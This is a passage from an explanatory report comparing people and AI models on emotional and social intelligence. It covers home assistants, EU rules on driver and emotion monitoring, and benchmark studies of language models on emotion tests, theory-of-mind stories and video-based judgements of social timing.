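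*Do We Still Need Conventional Holter ECGs* explains that an alert from the watch is not a diagnosis, and doctors should not prescribe blood thinners based on an alert alone. The watch is good for identifying who should have a proper test, but its makers have left the rest to doctors, including talking with a frightened patient.

### Home assistants rebuilt on language models

Amazon and Google now use language models to let their home assistants, Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, handle a much wider range of requests. Roepel (2026), in *Google Gemini Vs. Alexa Plus*, describes the two as the market leaders. Older assistants matched each request to a fixed list of commands. "Set a timer for ten minutes" fitted a template with a blank for the number of minutes, and ordinary code then set the timer. A language model can instead take in the request with a list of the devices in the home and write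 the command itself. This means it can interpret "it's gloomy in here" as a request for more light, even though nobody wrote a template for it. But it might also pick the wrong lamp, or reply with a remark about the weather.

Reports from 2026 describe new features in Alexa+ but also problems with reliability. *Alexa+ just got a major free update* (Wilmot, 2026) covers new smart-home controls, more links to other companies' services and more ways to pay. In mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026), Martin Thalberg, who has several Echo speakers, explains that he switched Alexa+ off after a week because Amazon had spoiled what used to work well. He wanted to use it for lights, timers, alarms, a shopping list and the radio. The old Alexa's limited understanding had often annoyed him, but he had still found it useful.

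Google has had similar trouble. In June, Ingraham (*Google Home Speaker review*, 2026) called the new speaker a modest update and asked whether Gemini was a good home assistant at all. Morgan (*This Google Home update just made Gemini more reliable*, 2026) reported a round of improvements on 5 October. By the end of the month, Diaz (*Google rolls out an update that finally tightens the screws on Gemini*, 2026) wrote that Gemini had been struggling and that Google was releasing a major fix.

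This evidence is thin compared with the crash data, because reviewers are describing their own homes and one exasperated columnist may not be typical. But two rounds of repairs in a month suggest that the problem was real. A speaker that understands far more than its predecessor can still have less functional intelligence if it does the old jobs less reliably. A light that came on every time mattered more to Thalberg than better conversation.

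### Where does the device end?

It has also become harder to say what the speaker itself can do. The small model that detects the wake word runs on the speaker's own chip. A model too large for that chip has to run in a data centre, so the speaker sends it Ruth's words and plays back the answer. If Owen asks the speaker what might be wrong with Ruth, he is in effect consulting a chatbot through it. The answers could get much better overnight without anything in the flat changing, and they would stop whenever the broadband failed.

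That complicates the forecast. The wake-word model is a clear case of functional intelligence without social ability. A speaker that calls a remote language model gets both from that model at once, so it isn't evidence that one came before the other. It also has no narrow job to be judged on, since people can ask it anything.

It is probably fairest to credit a device with what it does on its own chip and to judge the rest as one would judge any language model. Phones can now run small language models by themselves, so the division between the two is changing. A phone that could advise Owen on a train with no signal would be an everyday device with some general ability of its own.

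### Devices that monitor attention and emotion

Some companies want devices to respond to how people feel. One of them is Affectiva, whose founder, Rana el Kaliouby, trains computers to interpret facial expressions. In a talk covered in IEEE Spectrum's *Wouldn’t You Like Alexa Better*, she argued that an assistant should recognise when a wrong answer has annoyed someone, and apologise. She also thought that a partly automated car would need to know whether the driver was ready to take back control. She said the technology was still at the level of a toddler, able to handle basic emotions but not jealousy or pride. Scientists also dispute how much a face reveals about feelings.

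The European Union has since made driver monitoring compulsory, though the rules concern attention, not emotion. Under the General Safety Regulation of 2019, every new car has needed a drowsiness warning since July 2024 and a distraction warning since July 2026. A drowsiness system can work from steering alone, because tired drivers tend to drift and then correct sharply. Distraction systems typically use a camera to follow the driver's head and eyes. At more than 50 kilometres an hour, the car must warn a driver who has looked away from the road, for example down at a phone, for about three and a half seconds. At lower speeds the limit is six seconds. Carmakers may not pass the data to third parties.

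Engineers can check where a test driver was looking, and the car doesn't have to infer why. If Ruth watches the road on her drive home but is thinking about her performance review, the camera won't detect that she is distracted. A warning also helps only if the driver acts on it. PARTS found no clear benefit from lane-departure warnings alone, which is a reason for caution about how many crashes the new distraction warnings will prevent, although a warning may be more useful to a driver who is looking at a phone.

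EU law is much stricter about emotions. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The act does not treat pain or tiredness as emotions, so a haulage company can still install a system that wakes a driver who is nodding off. According to guidelines the European Commission published the same month, the ban covers inferences from biometric data such as a face or a voice. A call centre may therefore not use software to detect anger in its employees' voices, but it may use it on customers.

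If Ruth's employer were in the EU, the AI Act would ban it from using software to rate her mood from her face during the review. The ban applies only at work and school, so a speaker at home could still register that her "Fine" sounded tense, although the act classes emotion recognition there as high-risk. The ban also does not cover emotions inferred only from the content of a text, because the European Commission does not count that as biometric data. A chatbot may therefore work out from Owen's typed account that Ruth is upset, even if he types it at the office.

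## Do machines understand emotions and minds on written tests?

Psychologists have long tested people with questions much like Owen's typed account of Ruth's evening, and they score the answers against a key. Of the three standards for a match, machines do best on the test standard.

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five published tests to six language models: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took every test ten times, in a new conversation each time. The models averaged 81 percent correct, compared with 56 percent for the people in the studies that first tried out the tests.

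All six models scored more than one standard deviation above the human average. If human scores follow a bell curve, each model beat about five people in six. ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 scored more than two standard deviations above the average, a level that about one person in forty reaches. The models also tended to get the same questions right and wrong, so their scores are not fully independent.

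The table shows the results for each test. The "later sample" is 467 people whom Schlegel and colleagues recruited online, with 90 to 97 taking each test. Those who took either of the first two tests took a shortened version.

| Test | What the test-taker does | Basis of the answer key | People, original studies | People, later sample | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Picks the most effective action for someone in a distressing situation | Experts' judgement | 52% | 69% | 78% |
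| STEU | Names the likely emotion, or its likely cause | Theory of how emotions arise | 60% | 63% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Identifies two emotions that mix or follow each other | Theory and research on the signs of each emotion | 67% | 68% | 85% |
| GECo Regulation | Picks two thoughts in response to trouble at work | Theory of which thoughts help | 56% | 54% | 86% |
| GECo Management | Picks a response to somebody else's emotion at work | Theory of conflict management | 45% | 54% | 75% |

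### One question and its answer key

In a question from the last of these tests, a colleague you like tells you that he has lost his job and you will take over his projects. He starts to cry, and you have a meeting in ten minutes. You can listen until he seems calmer and risk being late, or cancel the meeting and take him for a coffee. You can tell him that the meeting is important and you may find time another day. You can bring him along so that your supervisor can help plan the handover, or cancel the meeting and start the handover at once.

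Each option represents one of five styles of handling conflict: accommodating, collaborating, compromising, competing and avoiding. The test's developers based the answer key on a conflict-management theory of which style suits which circumstances. Each style is the right answer to four of the 20 questions, so someone who always chose the same style, such as accommodating or avoiding, would score 20 percent.

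A high score on this test means agreement with a theory, and on the STEM it means agreement with a panel of experts. The models were presumably trained on much of the psychology behind the answer keys. That would make the tests easier for them, but it wouldn't make their answers worse if the psychology is right.

In *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues (2024) point out that most performance tests of emotional intelligence base the correct answers on the average answers of human participants. On such a test, a machine can beat most people by giving more typical answers than they do. The researchers gave GPT-4, now an old model, the text sections of the Russian version of the Mayer–Salovey–Caruso test, on which people average 100 with a standard deviation of 15. Over three attempts, GPT-4 scored between 117 and 128 for understanding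 emotions and between 103 and 110 for managing them. It scored only 85 to 88 for using emotions to help with thinking, which includes judging what feelings would be useful for a particular activity.

### How fair is the comparison with people?

Four of the five original human averages came from students and university staff, who may not represent adults in general. The later sample, made up of Americans and Britons with an average age in the late thirties, is closer to the median adult. It averaged 62 percent on the original questions, which cuts the models' lead from 25 points to 19.

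The wording of the questions probably matters more. The two GECo tests ask people what they themselves would think or do, while Schlegel and colleagues describe the models' task as choosing the correct option. In one GECo Regulation question, your boss ignores the big project you have just finished and complains that you neglected the others. One of the four answers is to think that he is always unfair and that you should consider quitting. Someone who admits they would brood like this loses marks, even if they know it does no good.

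The scores fit this explanation. Two of the four thoughts in each question are helpful, and a test-taker gets half a mark for each helpful one they choose. Picking two at random would earn 50 percent on average, and people scored only 54 to 56 percent. Adults probably know more than that about which thoughts help, so it is likely that many of them were answering honestly about their habits.

Without the two GECo tests, people in the later sample averaged 67 percent and the models averaged 80. The comparison is rough because people took shortened versions of two of the three remaining tests, but it suggests that the models' lead in knowledge about emotions was closer to 14 points than to 25.

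Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data. The full question lists for the STEM, the STEU and GEMOK-Blends were public before developers trained these models. The models did just as well on GECo Regulation, whose questions are copyrighted, but those could have been in the training data too.

*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence, using a test with an unpublished answer key. Test-takers read about 12 difficult situations in a team and choose the best and worst of four possible actions for each. The key is based on 109 experts' ratings of how effective each action would be. Scores run from −24 to 24, and guessing would give about zero.

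The human group was 276 applicants for pilot training, who took the test as part of their selection and so had strong reason to do well. Applicants like them also tend to score higher on such tests than the general population. They averaged 14.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4 over ten attempts, Copilot 17.5 and the assistant from you.com 16.8. ChatGPT, at 14.5, and Gemini, at 13.9, scored about the same as the applicants.

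The chatbots were not always reliable. Gemini and the you.com assistant sometimes called the same action the best in one attempt and the worst in another. In one situation, 59 percent of the applicants picked the experts' best action, but none of the five chatbots picked it in any of their ten attempts. A chatbot's good results on the other eleven situations would not help someone who asked it for advice about that one.

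### Tests that ChatGPT wrote

Choosing among four or five options is easier than inventing a good question, so Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test. They first told it the right answers to the questions it had got wrong, then asked it to write new questions and decide the correct answers.

A separate group of 434 people compared the 105 new situations with the old ones. They found no close match for 88 percent of them, so ChatGPT-4 had mostly done more than reword existing material. The 467 people in the later sample each took both versions of one test without knowing that AI had written one of them. They averaged 62 percent on the original tests and 63 percent on the new ones. People who did well on an original test also tended to do well on its new version, with a correlation of 0.46.

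Despite the equal averages, scores on some tests differed widely between versions. People got 93 percent right on ChatGPT's version of the STEM and 69 percent on the original, which makes ChatGPT's version too easy to separate good test-takers from poor ones. On GEMOK-Blends, they got 47 percent right on ChatGPT's version and 68 percent on the original.

That last figure is hard to interpret because ChatGPT-4 wrote the answer key. On some questions, only a few people chose the answer it had marked correct. Those questions may have been hard, or ChatGPT-4 may have been wrong about what the person in the story would feel. Schlegel and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT-4 was useful for drafting questions but could not replace trials with people.

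### Stories about what people believe

The usual test of theory of mind is a story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look when she comes back? The right answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there. Most children can answer such questions correctly by about age five.

Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared three models with 1,907 people on theory of mind tests. As summarised in *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs. It did as well as people or better on irony, hints and stories in which characters don't mean what they say. It did worse only on faux pas, where somebody says something hurtful or awkward without realising it.

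A harder test involves beliefs about beliefs. "Owen believes that Ruth thinks he knows nothing" contains three nested mental states: believing, thinking and knowing. For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote seven new stories that the models could not have seen in training. Each story came with true-or-false statements, which nested between two and six mental states. More than 29,000 people in the UK each judged one statement. GPT-4 got 89 percent of the theory of mind statements right, Google's Flan-PaLM 84 percent and people 90 percent. With five mental states, people did clearly better than GPT-4, scoring 98 percent to its 82. With six, GPT-4 scored 93 percent and people 82, but the difference was not statistically significant.

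Street and colleagues based the human figure on the majority answer to each statement under each set of conditions, from about 50 people at a time, rather than on individual scores. A majority is usually right more often than its individual members, so GPT-4 had probably overtaken the median adult on this test by January 2024, when the researchers ran it.

### What happens when the story changes

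Stories like Sally's are common in the text that models learn from, so a model might have learned the pattern of the story without learning to work out what anyone believes. Ullman (2023) tested this by making small changes to such stories. In the standard version of one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and a person who can't see inside believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95 percent probability that the person would believe it was full of chocolate, according to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026).

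The same survey describes a different kind of failure, in which models can correctly infer what a person believes but fail to use it to predict what the person will do. In one example, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket, and the crisps inside are mouldy. Models correctly answered that Mary didn't know about the mould, but often predicted that she would report it instead of paying.

Later models could still fail badly. In a test by Sclar and colleagues (2025), a program generated stories in which characters came and went, talked and moved things, and it searched for versions that models would find difficult. GPT-4o got 9 percent of these right, according to Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. They add that adults sometimes fail altered stories too, so a model's low score is weak evidence that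 it falls short of people unless people have tried the same stories.

The objection is weaker for models that reason before they answer. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5 and other reasoning models. They wrote a new story for each of Ullman's types of change, in case the models had learned his originals. The reasoning models consistently handled altered stories and reworded questions better. De Haan and colleagues think this is because the models found the right answer more reliably, not because they had acquired a new way of thinking about minds. That distinction makes little difference to the test standard. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the early failures are a poor guide to what leading models do now.

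Smaller models may still depend heavily on wording. Chen and colleagues describe a false-belief test of 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only 14 responded to whether the character knew that an object had moved, and none responded as strongly as people did. The models were much closer to people in their response to a change of verb, from "John thinks the book is in the…" to "John looks for the book in the…". A model can learn from ordinary text that "thinks" often comes before something false, but it has to follow the events of the story to keep track of what John has seen.

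Sahin and colleagues looked inside a model to find out how it keeps track. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model, and gave it pairs of nearly identical stories. In one story, for example, Alice looks away while something moves, and in the other she keeps watching. They then copied the output of a single attention head (one of the many small components that pass information between words) from one story into the other and measured how much the answer changed.

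One group of attention heads detected that Alice's belief no longer matched the world. A second group, later in the model, retrieved the old or the new location. The first group also detected when a photograph was out of date and when a copied list in a computer program no longer matched the original. Sahin and colleagues could push the model towards a different answer about Alice's belief by adding the signal for an outdated photograph to a story about her. This worked about as well as using the signal from stories about beliefs.

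So Qwen seems to do more than recite Sally's story, but much of its approach is a general method for noticing that a record is out of date. In people, by contrast, one brain region responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has some mechanism that deals only with beliefs. A false-belief test can't distinguish the general method from a belief-specific one, because both give the right answer. The general method might help Owen work out that Ruth doesn't know he has heard about her review, but it would not tell him how she would feel if she found out.

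### The same favour from two sides

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published a test that had no answer key. They wrote 24 stories about everyday help on a Chinese university campus and gave them to 48 students. In one story, it starts to pour after class, and a student shares an umbrella with another who has none. Half the students read every story as the person who needed help, and the other half as the helper. They all rated how grateful the person being helped would feel, from one to five.

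Those who imagined receiving the help rated their gratitude at 4.16 on average, while those who imagined giving it expected only 3.41. Helpers underestimated how grateful the other person would be.

Chen and colleagues gave the same texts to 12 recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 30 times each. The models' ratings changed with the situation much as people's did. People rated gratitude 1.3 points higher when the help was urgent than when nobody needed it, and the models' ratings rose by 1.2 to 1.8 points. But the side from which a model judged the favour made much less difference. The gap between the two sides ranged from 0.05 to 0.73 points, and for 11 of the 12 models it was clearly smaller than for people.

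The exception was ByteDance's Doubao-2.1-Pro, which matched people on gratitude but not on how willing the helper was or how hard it was to help. Telling the models that they were Chinese university students and should give their own genuine impressions widened the gap by an average of only 0.10 points, though they had fallen short of people by 0.44.

It isn't obvious that the models did worse than people. Human helpers and receivers disagree about how grateful the receiver is, and they can't both be right, so the gap between them is a bias. A chatbot without that bias might usefully tell Owen that Ruth appreciated his knock on the door more than he thinks. But it would also have to know that helpers tend to underestimate gratitude, and a model that gives much the same answer from both sides may not know that.

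The result also has practical limits. Only 24 students judged from each side, all from universities in one district of Shanghai. Chen and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, the feature that helped with altered stories. The models might have done better with it on, though the study doesn't show that they would.

### Does a high score carry over to other skills?

Psychologists use written tests because the scores predict other traits and behaviour. In people, scores on situational judgement tests correlate with job performance, helpful behaviour and empathy. Mittelstädt and colleagues caution against assuming the same of chatbots, since a chatbot that scores higher may not behave more considerately outside the test.

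Some evidence suggests that it does not. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 480 questions in English and Chinese. Some questions asked the models to choose the emotion in a passage from a list of 62. Others covered social judgement and the seriousness of a psychological crisis. The rest asked for a reply to someone in distress, and an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the replies in pairs.

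In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the questions with fixed answers, but their replies ranked seventh, eighth and sixth. Kimi K2's replies ranked first, though it came only sixth on the fixed answers. When a woman described how her husband had come home late and empty-handed on their anniversary, GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then gave her a structured list of solutions. Doubao's reply addressed the detail that hurt most, that he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife.

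All nine models were also worse at recognising hidden emotions than open ones. In one question, Mary has caught her husband deleting messages to an ex-girlfriend. She says the two of them are chatting so happily, and asks if he would like her to leave them to it. The expected answer is that she is dissatisfied or angry. No model got more than 38 percent of the English questions of this kind right.

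That seemingly poor result is hard to interpret because Lv and colleagues give no human score for comparison, and picking the exact emotion from a list of 62 would be hard for anyone. Some of the answers marked correct are also debatable. In one question, a bride asks the best man, who saw the groom misbehave at the bachelor party, whether he has noticed anything unusual. The approved answer is to advise her to postpone the wedding if she has serious doubts. Many sensible people would tell her to talk to the groom, which counts as wrong.

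The finding about replies relies on a single AI judge, which was also one of the models tested. Lv and colleagues had checked its judgements against those of professional counsellors, and it did not rank its own replies especially high. They also penalised long replies, which may have hurt models that tend to give lists. Even so, the reversal in the rankings is large enough to suggest that knowing what someone feels and replying well are partly separate skills in these models. None of these tests included faces, voices or pauses. How people judge such conversations falls under the conduct standard.

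By the test standard, models had overtaken the median adult on most published multiple-choice tests of emotional knowledge by early 2025, even allowing for the weaknesses of the comparison. The case is less settled for hidden feelings, because there is no human score to compare with, and for judgements that depend on which side a person is on, because people disagree about the right answer.

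## Can machines read people and judge timing in live situations?

A written test question describes the cues that matter, but in the flat Owen has to notice them himself. The bang lasts a fraction of a second, and Ruth's "Fine" is hardly longer. If he sees her face as she passes the kitchen, he sees it for about as long. Each cue is ambiguous, so he has to combine them with each other and with what he knows about her.

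He also has to decide when to act. A test-taker knows to answer when given a question, but nothing in the flat shows when to knock, and for a while the best response is to wait.

*Social Signal Bench* (Ravi, Bargum and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a model needs both sound and picture to read people. The researchers trained a fairly small model to recognise ten signals, such as hesitation, stress and scepticism, in 5- to 20-second clips of conversation. It scored 44.0 out of 100 on the full video, 22.1 without sound and 15.4 with sound but a black screen. Some of the drop probably occurred because the model was never trained on silent or black clips.

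### Eight skills, with timing the weakest

*PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 multimodal models on 1,000 questions about 630 video episodes from vlogs, interviews and research recordings of everyday life. AI agents drafted the questions, and five researchers with backgrounds in psychology all had to approve each one. One of the eight skills tested is timing, which means choosing whether to respond now, keep listening, wait or stay out of it. For example, if somebody frowns over a task but asks to finish explaining before anyone helps, the right choice is to keep listening.

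Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model from July 2026, came first, averaging 85.7 percent correct over the eight skills. Five people answered 300 of the questions, chosen at random, and averaged 84.8 percent. The table compares their scores with those of Gemini and Claude Opus 5, which came second.

| Skill | What the questions ask | People | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Who spoke to whom, and who did what | 91.9% | 93.8% | 91.9% |
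| Understanding | What state a person is in, and why | 82.8% | 82.2% | 79.8% |
| Need | What support the person wants, if any | 80.6% | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| Timing | Whether to respond now, listen, wait or stay out | 79.4% | 66.7% | 54.2% |
| Verbal response | What to say, and in what tone | 87.0% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Action | Whether to approach, step back, help or gesture | 85.1% | 93.6% | 89.4% |
| Memory | How earlier exchanges or preferences bear on the situation | 82.5% | 96.7% | 95.1% |
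| Risk | Whether a response respects consent, boundaries and safety | 89.2% | 93.2% | 89.0% |

Gemini matched people overall because its 14-point lead on memory made up for its 13-point deficit on timing. Memory questions come with the relevant history, so a model only has to apply it. Google's two models each got 66.7 percent of the timing questions right, while the other leading commercial models got between 49 and 54 percent.

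The comparison with people is less exact than the table suggests. The five people answered 35 timing questions, while the models answered all 72, and Hu and colleagues do not say how much of the video and sound the people had. Gemini's margin of error on timing runs from 56 to 77 percent, so it could be only slightly worse than people. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between people and the models that got about half the timing questions right.

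The models also tended to make the same mistakes. On 21 of the 72 timing questions, at least five of the eight commercial models picked the same wrong answer. Combining the eight models' answers by vote therefore got only 58 percent right, worse than Gemini alone. The models may share these mistakes because developers train chatbots to reply to every message, which gives them little practice in waiting.

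### Raw scores, verified scores and two controls

The percentages in the table are "raw" scores, which count right answers. For the "verified" score, each model also had to explain its answer briefly. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, gave the explanation one grade for how well the cues in the video supported it and another for whether its logic was coherent. Each grade is 1.2 (the top grade), 1.0 (adequate), 0.8, 0.5 or 0. For a right answer, Hu and colleagues multiply the two grades and divide by 1.44, so two top grades earn one full point and two adequate grades earn 1.0 × 1.0 ÷ 1.44, or 0.69 of a point. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good the explanation.

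Gemini's verified score was 80.0 overall but only 47.8 on timing. All 17 models had their lowest verified score on timing, and 14 also had their lowest raw score there. The models gave 569 correct timing answers. In half of these, the cues only weakly supported the explanation or contradicted it, compared with 8 percent of correct answers to other single-choice questions.

This could mean that models often guess right about timing without noticing the cues that matter. But the judge worked from written descriptions of the cues and was one of the 17 models. Psychology experts endorsed 90 percent of its decisions, though they saw each decision before giving their own opinion. There was also no verified human score to compare with the models' scores, and many people would struggle to explain how they knew when to speak.

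To find out how much the models learned from the videos, Hu and colleagues ran a question-only control, which gave models the question and possible answers but no video or transcript. Qwen3.5-9B scored 64.0 percent this way and 76.5 percent with the video and transcript. MiniCPM-V4.5 scored 57.2 and 69.7 percent. Both are small models, and the leading models may make better use of the video. Still, models can evidently answer many of these questions using general knowledge of how people behave or clues in the answer options. A score of 85.7 percent therefore only partly measures how well a model reads the people on screen.

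In another control, Qwen3.5-9B answered 40 memory questions. It got 82.5 percent right with the relevant history, 42.5 percent without it and 45 percent with an irrelevant history. Owen has a similar advantage over a stranger because he knows how Ruth usually behaves.

Extra training helped with almost everything except timing. Hu and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 3,657 worked examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to a question and training favours the correct ones. The model's overall raw score rose from 47.7 to 73.2 percent, but its timing score fell from 40.3 percent (29 questions right) to 31.9 percent (23) after the first stage and recovered only to 34.7 percent (25) after the second. With so few questions, the fall may be due to chance. Each training clip also contained only 32 small still frames, which may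 have left out the pauses and glances that timing depends on.

All this evidence comes from recordings. Hu and colleagues chose the moment for each question, so the models never had to detect that a decision was due. They did not test models in real time, where judging timing would probably be harder.

### What happens when people and models watch the same video?

*Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (Lorenzo-Louis, Luvison and Ivaldi, 2026) compares people and models more directly. Its videos came from Shelfy, a stationary robot that holds out a tray in public indoor spaces. Six people and six models predicted whether a particular passer-by would take something from the tray, or put something on it, within the next two seconds. In 25 of the 100 clips, the passer-by did. The other 75 clips ended about a second before the passer-by appeared largest on camera, so noticing that somebody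 was close would not give the answer.

The researchers scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of real cases caught with the share of "yes" answers that are right. Perfect prediction scores 1, and answering "yes" every time scores 0.40 on these clips. The five people who watched the video averaged 0.77, and the best reached 0.90. The best model on the same video, Qwen3.8-Max, scored 0.48, and allowing it much more reasoning raised its score only to 0.51.

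Gemini 3.6 Flash, the leader on *PsycheMME*, scored 0.43 on the video. It picked out 18 of the 25 people who used the tray, but also 40 of the 75 who didn't. On average, the human observers picked out 21 or 22 of the 25 who used it and nine or ten of the 75 who didn't. According to Lorenzo-Louis and colleagues, the models often judged only by whether somebody was approaching, while people could also use gaze, head and body direction, and whether the person's hands were full.

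Several models did better with one cropped picture of the person than with the whole video, and the best result on any input, 0.57, came from a single picture. These results are preliminary and come from a small set of clips and a handful of observers. They are still good evidence of a gap between people and models, because both had the same footage and were scored against what the passer-by went on to do.

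*SIV-Bench* (Kong, Zu and colleagues, 2025) also reports a large gap between people and models. Three crowdworkers got 74.4 percent of the questions right, compared with 45.5 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 39.0 percent for GPT-5.1. But these were the 200 questions on which models had made the most mistakes, out of a set of 5,455 about clips from TikTok and YouTube. Choosing questions this way would almost certainly produce a gap even if people and models did equally well on the full set. The main text also doesn't describe how the crowdworkers watched the clips, so their input may have differed from the models'.

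The mistakes are more informative than the size of the gap. The older models that Kong and colleagues tested on the full set often mistook a boss and an employee for colleagues. They could also assume that people in a classroom were a teacher and students, and they mistook two friends in different teams' uniforms for teammates. In each case, the model seems to have relied on the setting or one prominent detail and missed how the people were treating each other.

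### When a model comes close to a human rater

*ReactionBench* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gap between models and people. It uses videos in which people film themselves watching something, such as a film trailer. Human raters scored the strength of the viewer's reaction at several moments from 0 to 3, and models scored the same moments from 0 to 100. The researchers set aside one rater at a time and checked how often that rater put two moments in the same order as the average of the others. The held-out rater did so 60.7 percent of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash 58.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When models scored each moment separately, Qwen3.6-27B reached about 66 percent and beat the held-out rater.

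But 60.7 percent is a low bar, since random ordering would score 50. The scoring method also limited people's results. A rater who rated two moments equally got half a mark for that pair, and in 536 of 956 cases the held-out rater had given every moment in the video the same rating. People had only four ratings to choose from, while models had 101 and could separate moments that a person had to rate equally. The models got one still frame per second without sound, while the raters presumably watched the videos normally.

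In a second task, the model sees a viewer's reaction and has to pick which of four moments in the same video the viewer was watching. This leaves less room for opinion because the correct answer comes from the recording. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored highest at 50.9 percent, about twice the 25 percent expected from guessing. There is no human score for this task.

Zhao and colleagues then checked whether GPT-5 was using the viewer's reaction. On the 109 questions they could compare, it got 42.2 percent right with the real reaction, 38.5 percent with a different viewer's reaction and 37.6 percent with no reaction. These differences are too small to rule out chance, so GPT-5 may have mainly been picking the moment that looked most likely to get a reaction from any viewer.

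GPT-5 also explained why each viewer had reacted. Its explanations scored 2.69 out of 5 when it was shown the viewer's real reaction and 2.75 when it was shown somebody else's. A model can therefore give a believable reason for a person's laughter after looking at the wrong person. If a chatbot with a camera gave Owen a sensible explanation of why Ruth was upset, that would not show that it had read anything in her face.

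### Missing what people see at a glance

Some of these failures may start before any social judgement. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by researchers at Google, is a test of 544 questions that are easy for people. The researchers developed it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. People using only pen and paper got 90.8 percent right on 136 of those original questions, typically taking about a minute each. This slightly overstates how well people do, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three out of four people had answered correctly.

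The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, which was no worse than people. They averaged 86 percent when they had to answer correctly on every repeated try and every slightly altered version of a question. Visual perception errors accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about things that ordinary people can reliably see.

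Reading people depends on the visual skills that both tests measure, though neither test is mainly about social situations. A model that misjudges which way Ruth is facing will reason from a false premise, even if it does well on written tests of emotion. An assistant in the flat would have to be right every evening, so the lower figure of 86 percent is more relevant.

More visual input does not always improve a model's social judgement. *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (Weiner and Korpan, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Robotics-ER on records of people talking with social robots. Adding a still picture to the transcript raised the model's accuracy at identifying the robot's social errors and successes from 29.6 to 31.1 percent, but lowered its accuracy on finer judgements, such as how engaged the person was, from 38.2 to 34.2 percent. The differences are small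 and the study is preliminary, but the findings fit the robot-tray result, where several models did worse with video than with one picture.

### Twelve numbers about two bodies

Vision systems may lack simple information about 3D pose. Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, used 250 silent three-second videos of two people. At least ten volunteers had rated each video on several scales, including how far apart the two people were, whether they were facing each other and whether they were communicating. The researchers then measured how well the internal representations of more than 350 vision networks predicted those ratings.

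For comparison, Qin and Isik used software to estimate the three-dimensional positions of 45 joints and landmarks on each body, or 270 numbers per video. These numbers predicted volunteers' ratings of whether two people were facing each other more accurately than 99 percent of the networks did. They then reduced the 270 numbers to 12, which record only where each person is and which way each is facing. The 12 numbers did almost as well as the 270. Versions without depth did much worse.

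Adding the 12 numbers to what the networks had extracted brought their predictions closer to human judgement on every scale. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the average gain was 0.29 for whether people were facing each other, 0.15 for whether they were communicating and 0.08 for whether they were physically doing something together. Part of the gap may therefore come from missing information that engineers already know how to supply, which is a reason to doubt that the gap is permanent.

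The result covers only basic judgements, such as whether two people are talking, not whether one of them wants to be left alone. Qin and Isik expect that judging motives and intentions requires more than position and direction. They also averaged each person's pose over the whole clip, which removes any information about timing. Most of the networks were built to recognise images or actions, so the finding may not hold for the latest multimodal models.

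The robot-tray study also tested how well people and a small network could do the task from body movement alone. People who saw only a moving stick figure on a still background scored 0.57, well below the 0.77 of those who saw the video. A network with 3 million parameters, trained on stick figures for this one task, scored 0.49, as good as Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters and saw the full video. The small network took about 5 milliseconds per clip, not counting the time to extract the stick figure, while Qwen took 16 seconds. A cheap device with a narrow social job could therefore do about as well as a much larger general model, though both were far behind people on this task.

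### How much can a face reveal?

Better vision would not let a machine tell exactly what somebody feels, because a person's face may not show it. In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published a review of more than 1,000 findings about facial movements and emotions. They found that the usual studies fail to capture how differently people convey and interpret emotions in real life. The same scowl or smile may mean different things in different circumstances, according to the Child Emotion Lab's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* (2019), from a co-author's laboratory. Yet many people believe that anger, sadness, happiness, disgust, fear and surprise each have their own reliable expression, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* explains.

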